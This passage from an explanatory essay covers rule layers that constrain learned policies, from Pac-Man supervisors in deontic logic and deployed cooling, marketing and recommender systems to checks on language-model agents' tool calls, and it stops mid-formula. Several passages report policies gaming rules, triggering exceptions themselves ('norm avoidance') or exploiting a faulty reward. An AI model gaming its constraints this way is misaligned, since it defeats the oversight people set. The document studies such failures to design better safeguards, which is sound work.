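A trained classifier can generalise from recorded mistakes to similar situations, so it may prevent some mistakes the agent has not yet made. But it can also block safe actions and even let an agent repeat a mistake. Shperberg and colleagues suggest using the table to prevent exact repeats and the classifier to cover new cases. This keeps the guarantee against repeats, but the classifier can still block safe actions.

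*FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter for more complex systems. One network learns to estimate how safe an action is, and another learns to correct unsafe actions. The task policy trains through this filter and adapts to its corrections, without any safety term in its reward. As the policy improves, it produces fewer examples of danger, and the safety networks could become worse at recognising it. The method therefore keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations and continues to train the networks on them.

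Such a filter needs no hand-written model, but it has to encounter unsafe situations to learn, so it is better suited to simulators than to patients. Its outputs are also estimates from a neural network, so the clinical lead could not read them as she reads the wound rule, and the proofs for shields built from a known model do not apply to them.

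## How are the rules written, changed and reconciled?

The wound rule has so far been a single sentence with a yes-or-no answer. A working set of rules also contains exceptions, definitions and conflicts, and someone has to write all of these in a form that a computer can apply. For the Pac-Man supervisor, Neufeld and colleagues wrote the rules in *defeasible deontic logic*, a formal language made for this purpose. It is "deontic" because it deals with what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and "defeasible" because further information can overturn a conclusion. A program called a theorem prover works out what the rules imply in each situation.

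### The parts of a rule base

A car may not proceed at a red light, but it may turn right at one if this is safe. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses this traffic rule to show how much needs to be spelled out for a computer. The first half is a prohibition, and the second is a permission that acts as an exception to it.

The computer also needs definitions that link these rules to things it can observe. "Turning right counts as proceeding" extends the prohibition to right turns. "Moving within 1 metre of another object counts as unsafe" gives "safe" a measurable meaning, though a real rule base would need several more such definitions.

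Rules can also require opposite things. A driver must keep to the speed limit but ought to break it to get a dying child to hospital, so the rule base needs to give one rule priority over the other. The lower-priority rule then counts as satisfied, and the driver gets no penalty. Neufeld accepts this when the conflict is outside the driver's control, but not when the driver's own actions caused it. If the home-care agency assigned all its nurses to routine visits and then relied on an emergency rule to send an assistant to a patient with an open wound, the record would show full compliance even though the agency had caused the shortage.

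In the agency, the parts might look like this:

| Part | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | An assistant may not treat an open wound alone | Removes an option |
| Permission | An assistant with wound training may do so | Cancels the prohibition for some staff |
| Definition | A burst blister counts as an open wound | Links the rule to a recorded fact |
| Priority | The wound rule outranks a rule to send the nearest assistant | Settles a direct conflict |

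The writer also has to decide whether a rule can have exceptions. A *strict* rule can't, so a permission added later would have no effect on it. Neufeld and colleagues' ban on eating ghosts had no exceptions at first, but they made it defeasible in case they wanted to add some later.

### One decision, step by step

The ban forbids eating ghosts, but Pac-Man has no "eat" action. It can only move north, south, east or west, or stop. Definitions have to fill the gap, and the supervisor works through them before every move:

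1. It turns the state of the game into facts. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is at column 2, row 5.
2. It applies the definitions of distance. Moving north would take Pac-Man to row 4. The ghost is one cell away from there, so it counts as in range to the north.
3. It applies the definition of eating. Moving north with a scared ghost in range counts as eating the ghost.
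4. It applies the ban. Eating is forbidden, so moving north is forbidden too, and the supervisor removes it from the list.
5. The trained policy takes the highest-valued move that remains.

The ghost might have wandered off, which would have made moving north harmless, but the definition in step 3 is deliberately cautious and covers any move that could reasonably end with an eaten ghost. How strict the layer is therefore depends on the definitions as much as on the ban. At the agency, someone could loosen the wound rule without changing its text by deciding that a graze no longer counts as an open wound, so the clinical lead should own the definitions as well as the rule.

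The reasoning is fast enough for a game. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) report that the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most, with rule bases that rarely exceeded 50 rules.

### What the rules did to the game

The 2021 experiments used batches of 100 games. The 2022 paper repeated them with 1,000 games per batch and a policy trained longer, which changed some of the conclusions. All the results below come from policies that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

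| Rules in force | Games | Wins | Average score | Blue ghosts per game | Orange ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| No eating ghosts | 100 | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No eating blue ghosts | 100 | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a rule to avoid traps | 100 | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| None | 1,000 | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
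| No eating ghosts | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| No eating blue ghosts | 1,000 | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a rule to avoid traps | 1,000 | 90.1% | 1,361.1 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

In the small batches, the full ban cut the average score by 292 points. Each ghost is worth 200 points and the Pac-Man policy had been eating 1.70 per game, so the ban took away about 340 points. A few more wins made up the difference. The policy played the rest of the game about as well as before, without retraining.

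Pac-Man's record was no longer perfect in the larger batch, where he ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. In nearly all the violations that Neufeld and colleagues examined, he was caught between two scared ghosts and every available move risked eating one. They prove that the only other position with no lawful move is a dead end with a ghost at its entrance.

With the rule to avoid traps, wins fell from 94% to 87% in the small batches. That gap of seven wins between two batches of 100 could be chance, and the larger batches showed no such drop. They also showed no benefit from the rule, because Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts even without it.

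Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the longer training. One of the traps was in a part of the maze without food, so there was no reason for a better policy to go there. The violation reports had therefore exposed a weakness in one version of the policy, and the new rule patched it. The team would still keep the rule as extra security, which is reasonable when the rule has no downside. But such patches can accumulate over the years. An organisation that records which incident led to each rule can check after each retraining whether it still needs the rule.

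### When the unchanged policy stops fitting

Editing the rules without retraining works well as long as the policy's next-best choices are sensible. They weren't when Neufeld and colleagues added a rule against entering cells with power pellets in Pac-Man. The rule kept the ghosts from ever becoming scared, so Pac-Man ate none, but it won only 13.9% of its games.

Winning was still possible, because Pac-Man doesn't have to eat power pellets to win. But the policy kept choosing the blocked direction, and its second choice was sometimes to stand still. Pac-Man then waited beside the pellet until the situation changed or a ghost caught it. The rule also created four new places where a ghost could trap Pac-Man. A broader version of the rule closed off regions around the pellets, including food that Pac-Man needed to win, so Pac-Man lost every game.

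In a smaller maze with 15 cells and one ghost, even the ordinary ban did serious damage. Neufeld compared a policy trained only to score points with one also trained with a penalty for each move the supervisor judged forbidden.

| Training | Supervisor on during play? | Wins | Average score | Ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.000 |
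| Score and rules | No | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Score and rules | Yes | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

With the supervisor on, the policy trained only for points ate no ghosts but lost more than half its games. Training with the rules fixed this, though that policy still ate a ghost in about one game in seven when the supervisor was off. Using the same rules both in training and as a filter gave the best results.

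Late enforcement can cause violations as well as delays. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) compares a policy unprepared for its supervisor's interventions to a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road and has to turn back when the supervisor stops it at the entrance. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally.

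Retraining has its own weakness, because a policy can adapt only to facts in its inputs, while a rule layer can use any fact in the record. This mattered when Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts in the larger maze. The policy trained only for points, with the supervisor on, ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones, as the revised rules allowed. A policy trained with the revised rules ate almost no ghosts of either colour, because its inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours. Once Neufeld added colour to the inputs, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts per game.

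The agency could sensibly edit the rule first, since the edit takes effect at once, and then watch how the allocator performs within the new allowed set. If results drop sharply, the allocator needs retraining.

### When every option breaks a rule

If no lawful move remains, the supervisor gives each possible move a score and keeps the highest:

score = number of rules complied with − number of rules violated

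Rules that don't apply to the situation don't affect a move's score, and the policy chooses between moves with equal scores. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle that the Indian philosopher Kumārila discussed in the seventh century. When commands in the Vedas conflict, the principle is to follow the one that conflicts with the fewest others.

Anyone can check the result of counting, but counting is a sound measure of the lesser evil only if all the rules matter equally. Suppose the hospital has no beds and the agency's only free nurse is at the end of her shift, an hour's drive from a patient with an open wound. Sending her would break the rules against overtime and long drives, for a score of −2. Sending an assistant would break only the wound rule, for a score of −1, so under the supervisor's method the assistant would go.

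The score also depends on how the rules are drafted. If the clinical lead split the wound rule into one rule about cleaning wounds and another about dressing them, the assistant visit would break two rules and tie with the nurse visit, although nothing about the patient had changed. Counting the rules an option complies with causes a similar problem, because an option can offset a serious violation by meeting a couple of trivial requirements.

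These faults are hard to see in the Pac-Man example because its rules are nearly interchangeable. When a blue ghost and an orange ghost trap Pac-Man, eating either one breaks one rule. In the 1,000 games with the full ban, Pac-Man ate about as many blue ghosts as orange ones. Neufeld leaves weighted violations to future work.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, offer a better method. They give each rule a level and a weight. A program picks the options with the smallest total weight of violations at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties. If the wound rule is at level 2 and the rules on overtime and driving are at level 1, the nurse goes, however many level 1 rules this breaks. Weights are useful when several small violations should add up to a large one. Breaking three rules of weight 1 counts the same as breaking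 one rule of weight 3 at the same level.

A Pac-Man test of this approach used a rule base that put the blue ghost's safety above everything else. Pac-Man also had to avoid orange ghosts until it had eaten a ghost of either colour. In 1,000 games it ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones. It ate some of the orange ghosts after that restriction had ended, but the low number of blue ones suggests that the priority worked.

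Under the plain ban, their version ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games and the original supervisor ate 43, a difference small enough to be chance. Their version also took about a third less time. They report a lower win rate than the original when only blue ghosts were protected, but that comparison uses the old batch of 100 games. In the later batch of 1,000, the original won 89.3% of games, slightly less than their version's 90.6%.

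Levels and weights require someone to decide in advance which rules matter more. This is uncomfortable, but the agency's coordinators already make the same judgement when they have to choose on the spot between two bad options. With levels, the clinical lead can make that judgement beforehand, and others can read it.

### Rules for after a rule is broken

Some rules, which logicians call *contrary-to-duty* obligations, apply only after another rule has been broken. Neufeld and colleagues required Pac-Man to stand still if it broke the rule against eating ghosts. In one recorded position with no lawful move, this added requirement meant that going east or west broke two rules and standing still broke one, so the supervisor recommended standing still.

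Such rules are easy to write wrongly. Hatschka and colleagues use logic puzzles called deontic paradoxes to find encodings that fail. The most useful one here has three rules about a holiday cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

Only the third sentence is an exception to the first, because it permits a fence by the sea. Under the second, a white fence inland is still a violation, though a less serious one. The agency could easily confuse the two kinds of rule. Suppose its rules are that an assistant may not treat an open wound alone, and that if one does, a nurse must watch by video. Someone who encodes this as "an assistant may treat an open wound if a nurse watches by video" has turned a remedy into a permission. Because the allocator scores assistant visits higher, it would send assistants alone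 to treat open wounds all the time, and the log would show no violations.

The seaside exception leaves open whether a fence by the sea must still be white. Hatschka and colleagues decide that it need not be. The answer might well be different for wounds, because the clinical lead may still want a nurse on the video link when a flood allows assistants to treat wounds alone. The computer can apply either version, but the clinical lead has to choose one.

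Two other puzzles show why standard deontic logic, the best-known system of this kind, is a poor basis for a rule layer. In the first, a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which burning the letter would satisfy. In the second, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. Standard deontic logic cannot rank the two duties, and the contradiction makes every action obligatory. Hatschka and colleagues' encoding avoids both results.

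The original supervisor also handled duties that can be met in several ways badly, because it treated an action as a violation only if the rules forbade that particular action. For example, either a nurse visit or a hospital referral satisfies the wound rule. Neufeld shows that the supervisor would turn such a rule into two separate duties. Because only one action is possible at a time, each duty would forbid the action that meets the other. In the corrected version, a violation occurs when something is obligatory and the facts, including the chosen action, don't establish that it happened. Either a nurse visit or a referral then complies, but a phone call doesn't.

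Some requirements are still hard to write as rules. Neufeld notes that the supervisor's logic can't handle duties that depend on time, which would exclude a rule such as "call the patient back within 30 days". Hatschka and colleagues give the example of making sure a child stays dry, which requires checking the weather as well as not pouring water on the child. Requirements like these need the forward-looking methods used for shields.

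### Breaking a rule now to avoid breaking more later

Neufeld also used violation counts in training, in a game where a merchant carries goods across a map. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack there, it must negotiate, and unloading its goods counts as negotiating. The only route passes through one dangerous area. When trained with a fixed penalty for any violation, the merchant fought the bandits, because entering the area had already broken a rule and fighting did not increase the penalty. When training also used the number of violations to choose between equally penalised actions, the merchant unloaded its goods.

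In a second version of the map, the merchant could avoid another dangerous area, but the detour led through two more. The trained merchant entered the first area instead of taking the detour, which kept total violations down.

The original supervisor would have prevented this deliberate violation, because it removes every forbidden action whenever a lawful one exists. Whether such a violation is acceptable depends on the rule. It makes sense for a delivery company that wants to minimise parking offences. At the agency, it would mean denying one patient a clinician today, a certain harm, because the allocator predicts that this will spare two patients next week. For a rule that protects individuals, the supervisor's stricter approach seems right, with a shield added to look ahead where one can be built.

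The same paper also makes the supervisor much faster. The software computes a table beforehand of how many rules each action would break under every combination of relevant facts, so it doesn't have to call the theorem prover at every step. Computing the table took about half a second for the merchant game and cut training time by more than 99%. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so 20 such facts produce over a million. After editing the rules, the team would have to recompute the table but wouldn't have to retrain the policy.

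### From stakeholders to trained behaviour

All of these systems start with rules that the researchers wrote themselves. In an organisation, several groups have a say in the rules, and they may agree on a rule but disagree about its exceptions. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), proposes a pipeline that starts with these disagreements and ends with a trained agent.

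Each group supplies a list of arguments and states which arguments defeat which others. In one example, a self-driving taxi is subject to a rule against stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are exempt unless they are out of service. The police argue that the exemption does not apply on a high-speed road or when a parking space is nearby. A program called the judge collects the arguments that fit the situation and works out whether the rule still applies. If two arguments defeat each other, a ranking of the groups decides between them.

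If the ranking doesn't settle the matter, the judge treats the rule as not applying. At the agency, an unresolved dispute between two equally ranked managers would therefore suspend the wound rule. It would be wiser for a safety rule to apply by default.

The judge assesses the result after the agent has acted, so it is not a rule layer in the sense used so far. The agent learns one set of values for reward and another for violations, and it gives priority to avoiding violations, but nothing blocks a forbidden action. An operator can switch an existing rule on or off after training, because the agent trained with both settings, but adding a new rule requires retraining the agent. Alcaraz warns that attackers could target this switch and suggests excluding the most sensitive rules from it.

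Writing out every exception to a rule is slow, so the pipeline includes an algorithm that learns exceptions from records of behaviour and presents them as a readable graph of arguments. The rule itself has to be known beforehand. The algorithm could save a lot of drafting, but records show what people did, which may differ from what they were allowed to do. If nurses were scarce on Fridays and coordinators often sent assistants to patients with open wounds instead, the algorithm might propose Friday as an exception. The clinical lead should approve each exception before it takes effect.

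A learning system can also exploit exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues tried a version of the ghost ban that lapsed for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man broke the ban 55 times but ate 97 ghosts. They believe the rewards for the extra ghosts led the policy into situations where it couldn't avoid eating the first one. The evidence is thin, since Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts under the ordinary ban and the difference between 43 and 55 could be chance.

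Alcaraz calls the general problem *norm avoidance*, and his test cases include agents that trigger an exception themselves. Suppose the agency allowed assistants to treat open wounds whenever no nurse was free. Because the allocator prefers assistant visits, it could learn to assign the nurses early in the day to patients who didn't need them, so that none was free later. Alcaraz doubts that drafting exceptions more carefully is enough, because design flaws in software have so often gone unnoticed. It would still help to tie each exception to something the allocator can't influence, such as a flood warning or the clinical lead's signature.

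## What have deployed allocation and control systems shown?

Companies have run learned policies under explicit limits in cooling plants, marketing campaigns and recommender systems. Most published trials report gains over the previous method, but they also show that a limit can be much weaker than it looks. A *fixed limit* restricts something the software sets or can count, such as the temperature it requests from a machine. A *predicted limit* restricts a later result, such as the temperature the water reaches, which the software must forecast for every option.

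### Cooling two commercial facilities

The best-documented case is a cooling controller that DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane tested at a university and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how it ran each site's chiller plant, the machinery that cools water for the air conditioning. Normally a hand-written program decides which machines run and sets their targets. The learned controller controlled 12 of these settings instead, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps, to reduce energy use.

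It had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on later sensor readings. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

1. It read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates.
2. It generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all the limits on actions.
3. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use, and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach in the next 15 minutes.
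4. It discarded every combination that the networks predicted would break a limit on readings.
5. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. In 5% of cases it tried a promising one that the networks were unsure about, to collect data.

The first filter also made the search manageable by limiting the actions. Without it, even a coarse grid of settings would have had about 10 million combinations. Exploration came after both filters, so exploratory actions had to pass them too.

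The second filter includes a margin for uncertainty. For an upper limit u, a combination passes if

μ + α · σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of their ten predictions, and α was set to 1. The choice by energy use has a similar margin. In the invented example below, the water may not exceed 45°F.

| Option | Meets limits on actions? | Predicted peak, with margin (°F) | Predicted power, with margin (kW) | Result |
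|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | – | – | Never considered |
| B | Yes | 44.6 + 0.6 = 45.2 | 480 + 10 = 490 | Discarded |
| C | Yes | 44.2 + 0.3 = 44.5 | 510 + 10 = 520 | Chosen |
| D | Yes | 43.5 + 0.2 = 43.7 | 505 + 30 = 535 | Not chosen |

Option B would use the least power and its predicted temperature is below the limit, but the networks' predictions for it vary too much. Option D has lower predicted power use than C, but the prediction is less certain.

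### What the two filters guarantee

The software blocks Option A before it reaches the plant, whatever the networks have learned, because it only has to compare the settings with numbers in a file. Option C is safe only if the networks are right. If they underestimate the peak temperature by 1°F, the water will reach 45.2°F and break the limit, even though all the software worked as designed.

The margin gives limited protection. If prediction errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an option that only just passed would break its limit about 16% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because ten networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Searching for low energy use raises the risk further. Cooling less saves energy, so the options that use the least energy tend to be close to the limits, and those whose temperature the networks underestimate are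 more likely to pass.

Luo and colleagues ran into a more basic failure. The old program had kept many settings constant, so networks trained on its records often ignored the settings and based their predictions only on the plant's current state. Such a network predicts the same reading for every option, so the second filter would keep all 100,000 or discard them all. Standard accuracy scores did not reveal the fault, because the predictions fitted the old records well. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the prediction with what engineers expected. To fix it, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from the learned controller's more varied operation, although they had about ten times as much data from the old program.

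The team also retrained the networks every day, so the second filter could become stricter or looser overnight without anyone editing a limit. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator would need that day's networks as well as a record of the rules in force.

The guarantee for fixed limits is firmer but covers only what the controller requests. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a request for 45°F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43°F. The learned controller learned to request 47°F, which still met a 45°F limit on the main sensor. This saved energy and broke no rule. But if the main sensor had been wrong instead, the same behaviour could have made the water too warm while the readings stayed within the limit.

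Even a fixed limit can fail if someone enters it wrongly. Luo and colleagues found limits written in different units from those the sensors used. If a sensor reported chilled water temperature in Celsius, an upper limit of 45 meant as Fahrenheit would almost never block anything.

### What the trials measured

The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the old program at one site and 13% less at the other. The two controllers ran on alternate days for three months, so they faced similar weather and demand. The researchers left out the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had tuned the old program beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant.

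The trials are good evidence that a learned policy can save energy within tight limits, but weaker evidence about savings over a whole year. They took place as the seasons changed, and the controller saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines run near capacity and the controller has fewer options.

The controller kept readings within its limits most of the time, about as often as the old program did. That is reasonable when a miss means an office gets slightly too warm, but it would not be enough for the wound rule. Luo and colleagues did not have time to run versions with and without each safeguard side by side, so the trials don't show how much each safeguard helped or how much extra energy the limits required.

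### Writing the limits and changing them in use

Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values for the reward from anyone, although a penalty would seem to suit the limits on readings, since the facility managers could tolerate small violations. To set a penalty, a manager would have to say how much energy is worth using to avoid an extra degree for an hour. Limits were easier to discuss, but managers still struggled to list them all in advance, even when they could readily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable.

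The team put each site's limits in a *facility configuration*, a file that also lists the site's sensors, available settings and objective, so the same learning algorithm could run both sites. Each limit is an inequality, such as a maximum of 42 for a chiller's temperature setting. One more complex limit compared a temperature with a formula that used nested minimums and maximums to combine six other quantities, some read from sensors and others chosen by the managers. The formula is explicit, but few managers could read it and judge whether it was right, and enabling them to do so is much of the purpose of a rule layer.

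The researchers changed the limits several times during the trials. Sometimes no combination of settings passed the filters, which the researchers traced to conflicting limits. They also regularly compared the learned controller's decisions with the old program's. Several times, the old program had taken an action that the learned controller would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. Some limits on readings were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers worked with Trane to fix the conflicts and relax the limits.

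The old program's record was decent evidence that these actions were tolerable. But both methods of finding faults reveal only limits that are too strict. A missing limit doesn't block anything or leave the controller without options, so it would go unnoticed until a reading or a person showed that something was wrong. A team that edits its limits this way will tend to loosen them over time, and needs a separate way to look for missing ones.

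In one case, the team replaced a learned decision with rules. Chillers were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off required knowing that the others could handle the load for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to choose the number of chillers. The learned controller chose the other settings.

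The old program remained available throughout. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's actions. Control returned to the old program automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also end the session by hand, after which only a person at Trane could restart it. The building's own control system also checked every action and could change it before it reached the equipment.

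This fallback partly compensates for the weakness of predicted limits, since it responds to measured violations even when the networks did not predict them. It works because people usually have time to correct a mistake in a cooling plant. For the home-care agency, discovering afterwards that an assistant had treated an open wound alone would be too late.

### Google's data centres

The commercial controller was developed from one that Google used in its own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the 2016 version only made recommendations. Operators found that carrying these out took too much effort, so the 2018 version controlled the cooling directly.

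Google checked each action twice, first in the cloud against a list of limits that the data-centre operators had defined, and then on site against the local control system's own list. The second check can catch a faulty instruction from the cloud, but not an action that breaks a rule missing from both lists. The system also discarded actions with uncertain predictions, and operators could return to the old on-site rules at any time.

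The team set narrow limits at first, accepting smaller savings for greater reliability, and planned to widen them as the technology matured. Starting narrow makes sense when people are unsure of a new policy, because someone has to decide each time to widen the limits. The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months, which Gamble and Gao attribute to more training data.

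That 30% is not comparable with the 9% and 13% from the commercial trials. Google measured against performance before the system was introduced, so other changes to the data centres could have contributed, whereas Luo and colleagues alternated days between their controller and a tuned competing one. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from another learned controller in a working data centre. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are often hard to compare and may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect.

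Sources also disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, counts the commercial trials but excludes the data-centre controller unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe their core reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The label makes little difference to the rule layer, because in both systems neural networks predict the results of possible actions and explicit limits determine which actions the software may choose.

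### Marketing messages with a budget

Allocators in online businesses also mix fixed and predicted limits. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (Wei, Bencina and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides which marketing messages, if any, to send each LinkedIn member. A neural network estimates how much each message would change the member's behaviour. An optimiser then chooses the assignments with the largest total effect within a set of limits.

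The cap on messages per member is fixed. The optimiser applies it to each member separately, and an undelivered message can't push anyone over it. The limits on total cost, total deliveries and unwanted side effects apply to predicted totals, because a member may not visit the site that week or another advertiser may win the ad space. A second model therefore estimates the chance that each message will be delivered.

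Wei and colleagues added the controls on cost and delivery after an early test in which the new system delivered fewer messages than the old one. Comparing total bookings therefore partly measured the number of messages rather than how well the system had chosen them. The team then required the new system to stay within the old system's usual range of cost and deliveries.

They also built a controller that adjusts the cost target after each round:

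new target = old target + κ · (planned spending so far − actual spending so far) / r

Here κ sets the size of the adjustment, and r is a running estimate of actual spending as a share of predicted spending. The new target must stay between a fixed minimum and maximum. Suppose a campaign has spent $44,000 instead of the planned $50,000, the old target is $10,000, κ is 0.5 and r is 0.8. The formula gives $10,000 + 0.5 · $6,000 / 0.8 = $13,750. If the maximum is $12,000, the new target is $12,000.

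Even this maximum limits only predicted spending. If actual spending came to 1.1 times the prediction because more messages than expected got through, the round would cost $13,200. The controller would correct for this in later rounds, which is fine for a quarterly budget. Unlike the cooling limits, which people renegotiated, this limit changes automatically, so someone needs to be responsible for setting the spending plan and the fixed minimum and maximum.

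When the optimiser runs out of time, the system reuses the previous period's penalties for the shared limits. Each member's cap still holds because the optimiser enforces it separately, but the new totals may exceed the shared limits because the penalties are out of date. Wei and colleagues report that this fallback achieves over 99% of the best possible result when conditions are stable.

In an eight-week trial with members split evenly between the two systems, the new one raised a measure of long-term value by 7.20% (95% confidence interval 0.31% to 14.09%), so the true gain could be very small. The new system replaced both the old targeting models and the old assignment method, so the trial can't show how much the optimiser or its limits contributed.

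In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) combine both types of limit in a single calculation for ride discounts at Lyft. The method can exclude ineligible offers, such as a subscription for someone who already has one. The coupon budget holds only on average, and only if the model of customer behaviour is right. Using historical records, they estimate a 19% gain in long-term customer value over Lyft's past practice, and they present the policy as a candidate for a live trial.

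### Changing the model and keeping the budget

*LCM-Promo* (Midavaine, Fok and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company iFood replaced the model that predicts how lapsed customers respond to discounts, but kept the same overall budget limit and optimiser. Neufeld and colleagues did the reverse with Pac-Man, changing the rules above an unchanged policy. In iFood's one-month trial in Brazil, 10% of lapsed customers got offers based on the new model. Their conversion rate was 1% higher than under the old model, and promotions cost 6% less. iFood then extended the new model to all lapsed customers.

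Only the response model differed in this trial, so it isolates the effect of the learned part better than LinkedIn's does. The separation also had a practical benefit, because the company could replace the model without renegotiating the budget. But the 1% gain is hard to interpret because Midavaine and colleagues give no margin of error.

The new model's structure guarantees that the predicted chance of an order never falls as the discount grows, whatever the model has learned. The model estimates the probability that each discount is the smallest one that would persuade a customer. To predict the chance of an order at a given discount, it adds the probabilities for that discount and all smaller ones. If the probabilities are 10% for no discount, 15% for a small one and 20% for a large one, the predicted chances of an order are 10%, 25% and 45%. The probabilities themselves are learned,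 so they could still be too high or too low.

### Dividing up a recommender's resources

At Meta, the learned policy is a language model that adjusts the settings of a recommender system every three days. In *CORAL*, Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first used it to divide a fixed budget among the sources that supply candidate videos. The model proposes changes within a set range for each source. If the total is over budget, ordinary code replaces the proposal with the nearest allocation that fits.

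Azhar and colleagues state that every allocation meets the budget by construction. This is convincing for a budget of candidate videos, because the code can add up the shares. In their second application, the model assigned more or less computing power to different groups of users. The total consumed presumably varies with how much those people use the service, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the consumption figures the code receives.

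The first application went through three rounds of live tests. The second round reallocated the budget more aggressively and had no significant effect. The third raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. The second application saved millions of dollars a year in computing capacity, and a further round increased those savings by 44% without a significant change in engagement. People supervised the system throughout, though Meta plans to rely more on automatic limits as confidence grows.

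The unsuccessful second round also stayed within budget. A budget limits the loss from a mistake, but it doesn't make the allocation useful. In *SolarChain-Eval*, Ou, Xu and Zhang (2026) found a more serious version of this problem in a simulated energy market. When they removed the penalty for relying on physically impossible reports of solar output, the trained policies exploited those reports. A layer that set bounds and reviewed risky actions reduced some of the risks but could not fully make up for the faulty reward.

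### Letting the policy set the limit

In a hotel trial, a learned policy set a limit for ordinary code to follow, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Rawat describes how China Lodging Group used the policy to choose an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30% for its unsold rooms. An optimiser then divided the rooms among booking channels, such as members and travel agencies, without exceeding that average. Managers had been unwilling to act on allocations they couldn't explain, but they already thought in terms of average discounts.

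In a 2015 pilot at five hotels in Shanghai, revenue per available room rose by 11.8% compared with weighted combinations of similar hotels. The sample was small, but the chain adopted the system. The design gave managers a single number to question. The policy could choose only from the three discount options and could not decide which channel got which rooms.

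## Does the separation hold for agents built on language models?

A rule layer can still sit above a language model policy, but it guarantees less. The allocators and controllers described so far chose from a short list of options or a range of numbers. An *agent* here is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database search, an email program or a payment service. The layer can check each call before the tool runs, but it can't list every call the model might make or calculate their consequences.

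### What changes when the policy calls tools

Suppose the home-care agency replaces its allocator with an agent that reads patient records, books visits and writes to families. The wound rule still works for bookings, because a booking has a field for the type of staff and the layer can look up the wound in the patient's record. The rule is harder to apply to emails, because the agent could write an unlimited number of different ones. An email that tells a daughter how to dress her father's open wound may defeat the rule's purpose even though it books nobody.

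Masking needs a list of options, and the only such list for a language-model agent is its list of tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a commercial service that masks at this level. When the agent requests its list of tools, the service leaves out any that the rules would forbid regardless of the arguments. For the other tools, the rule layer has to wait for a complete call before checking it. An email that breaks the rules has no obvious substitute, so these systems usually refuse the call, ask a person, or send the problem back to the model.

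The facts the layer checks in a call also aren't equally reliable. In one of AWS's examples, a bulk discount requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from the login data, which the model can't change, but the model fills in the quantity. The rule can reject a quantity of 40, but it can't check whether a quantity of 50 is what the customer asked for.

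The biggest loss is a shield's ability to look ahead, which requires a model of what can happen next. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out that an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, that a task can take from a handful of steps to thousands, and that an agent able to write code can make itself new tools. Nobody can compute a winning region for such a system. Their rules instead depend on what the agent has already done.

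### Rules that depend on the path

The *path* is the sequence of steps the agent has taken so far on a task, with the input and output of each. Before the next step, each rule j calculates a score:

v_j(A, P, x, Σ), a number from 0 to 1

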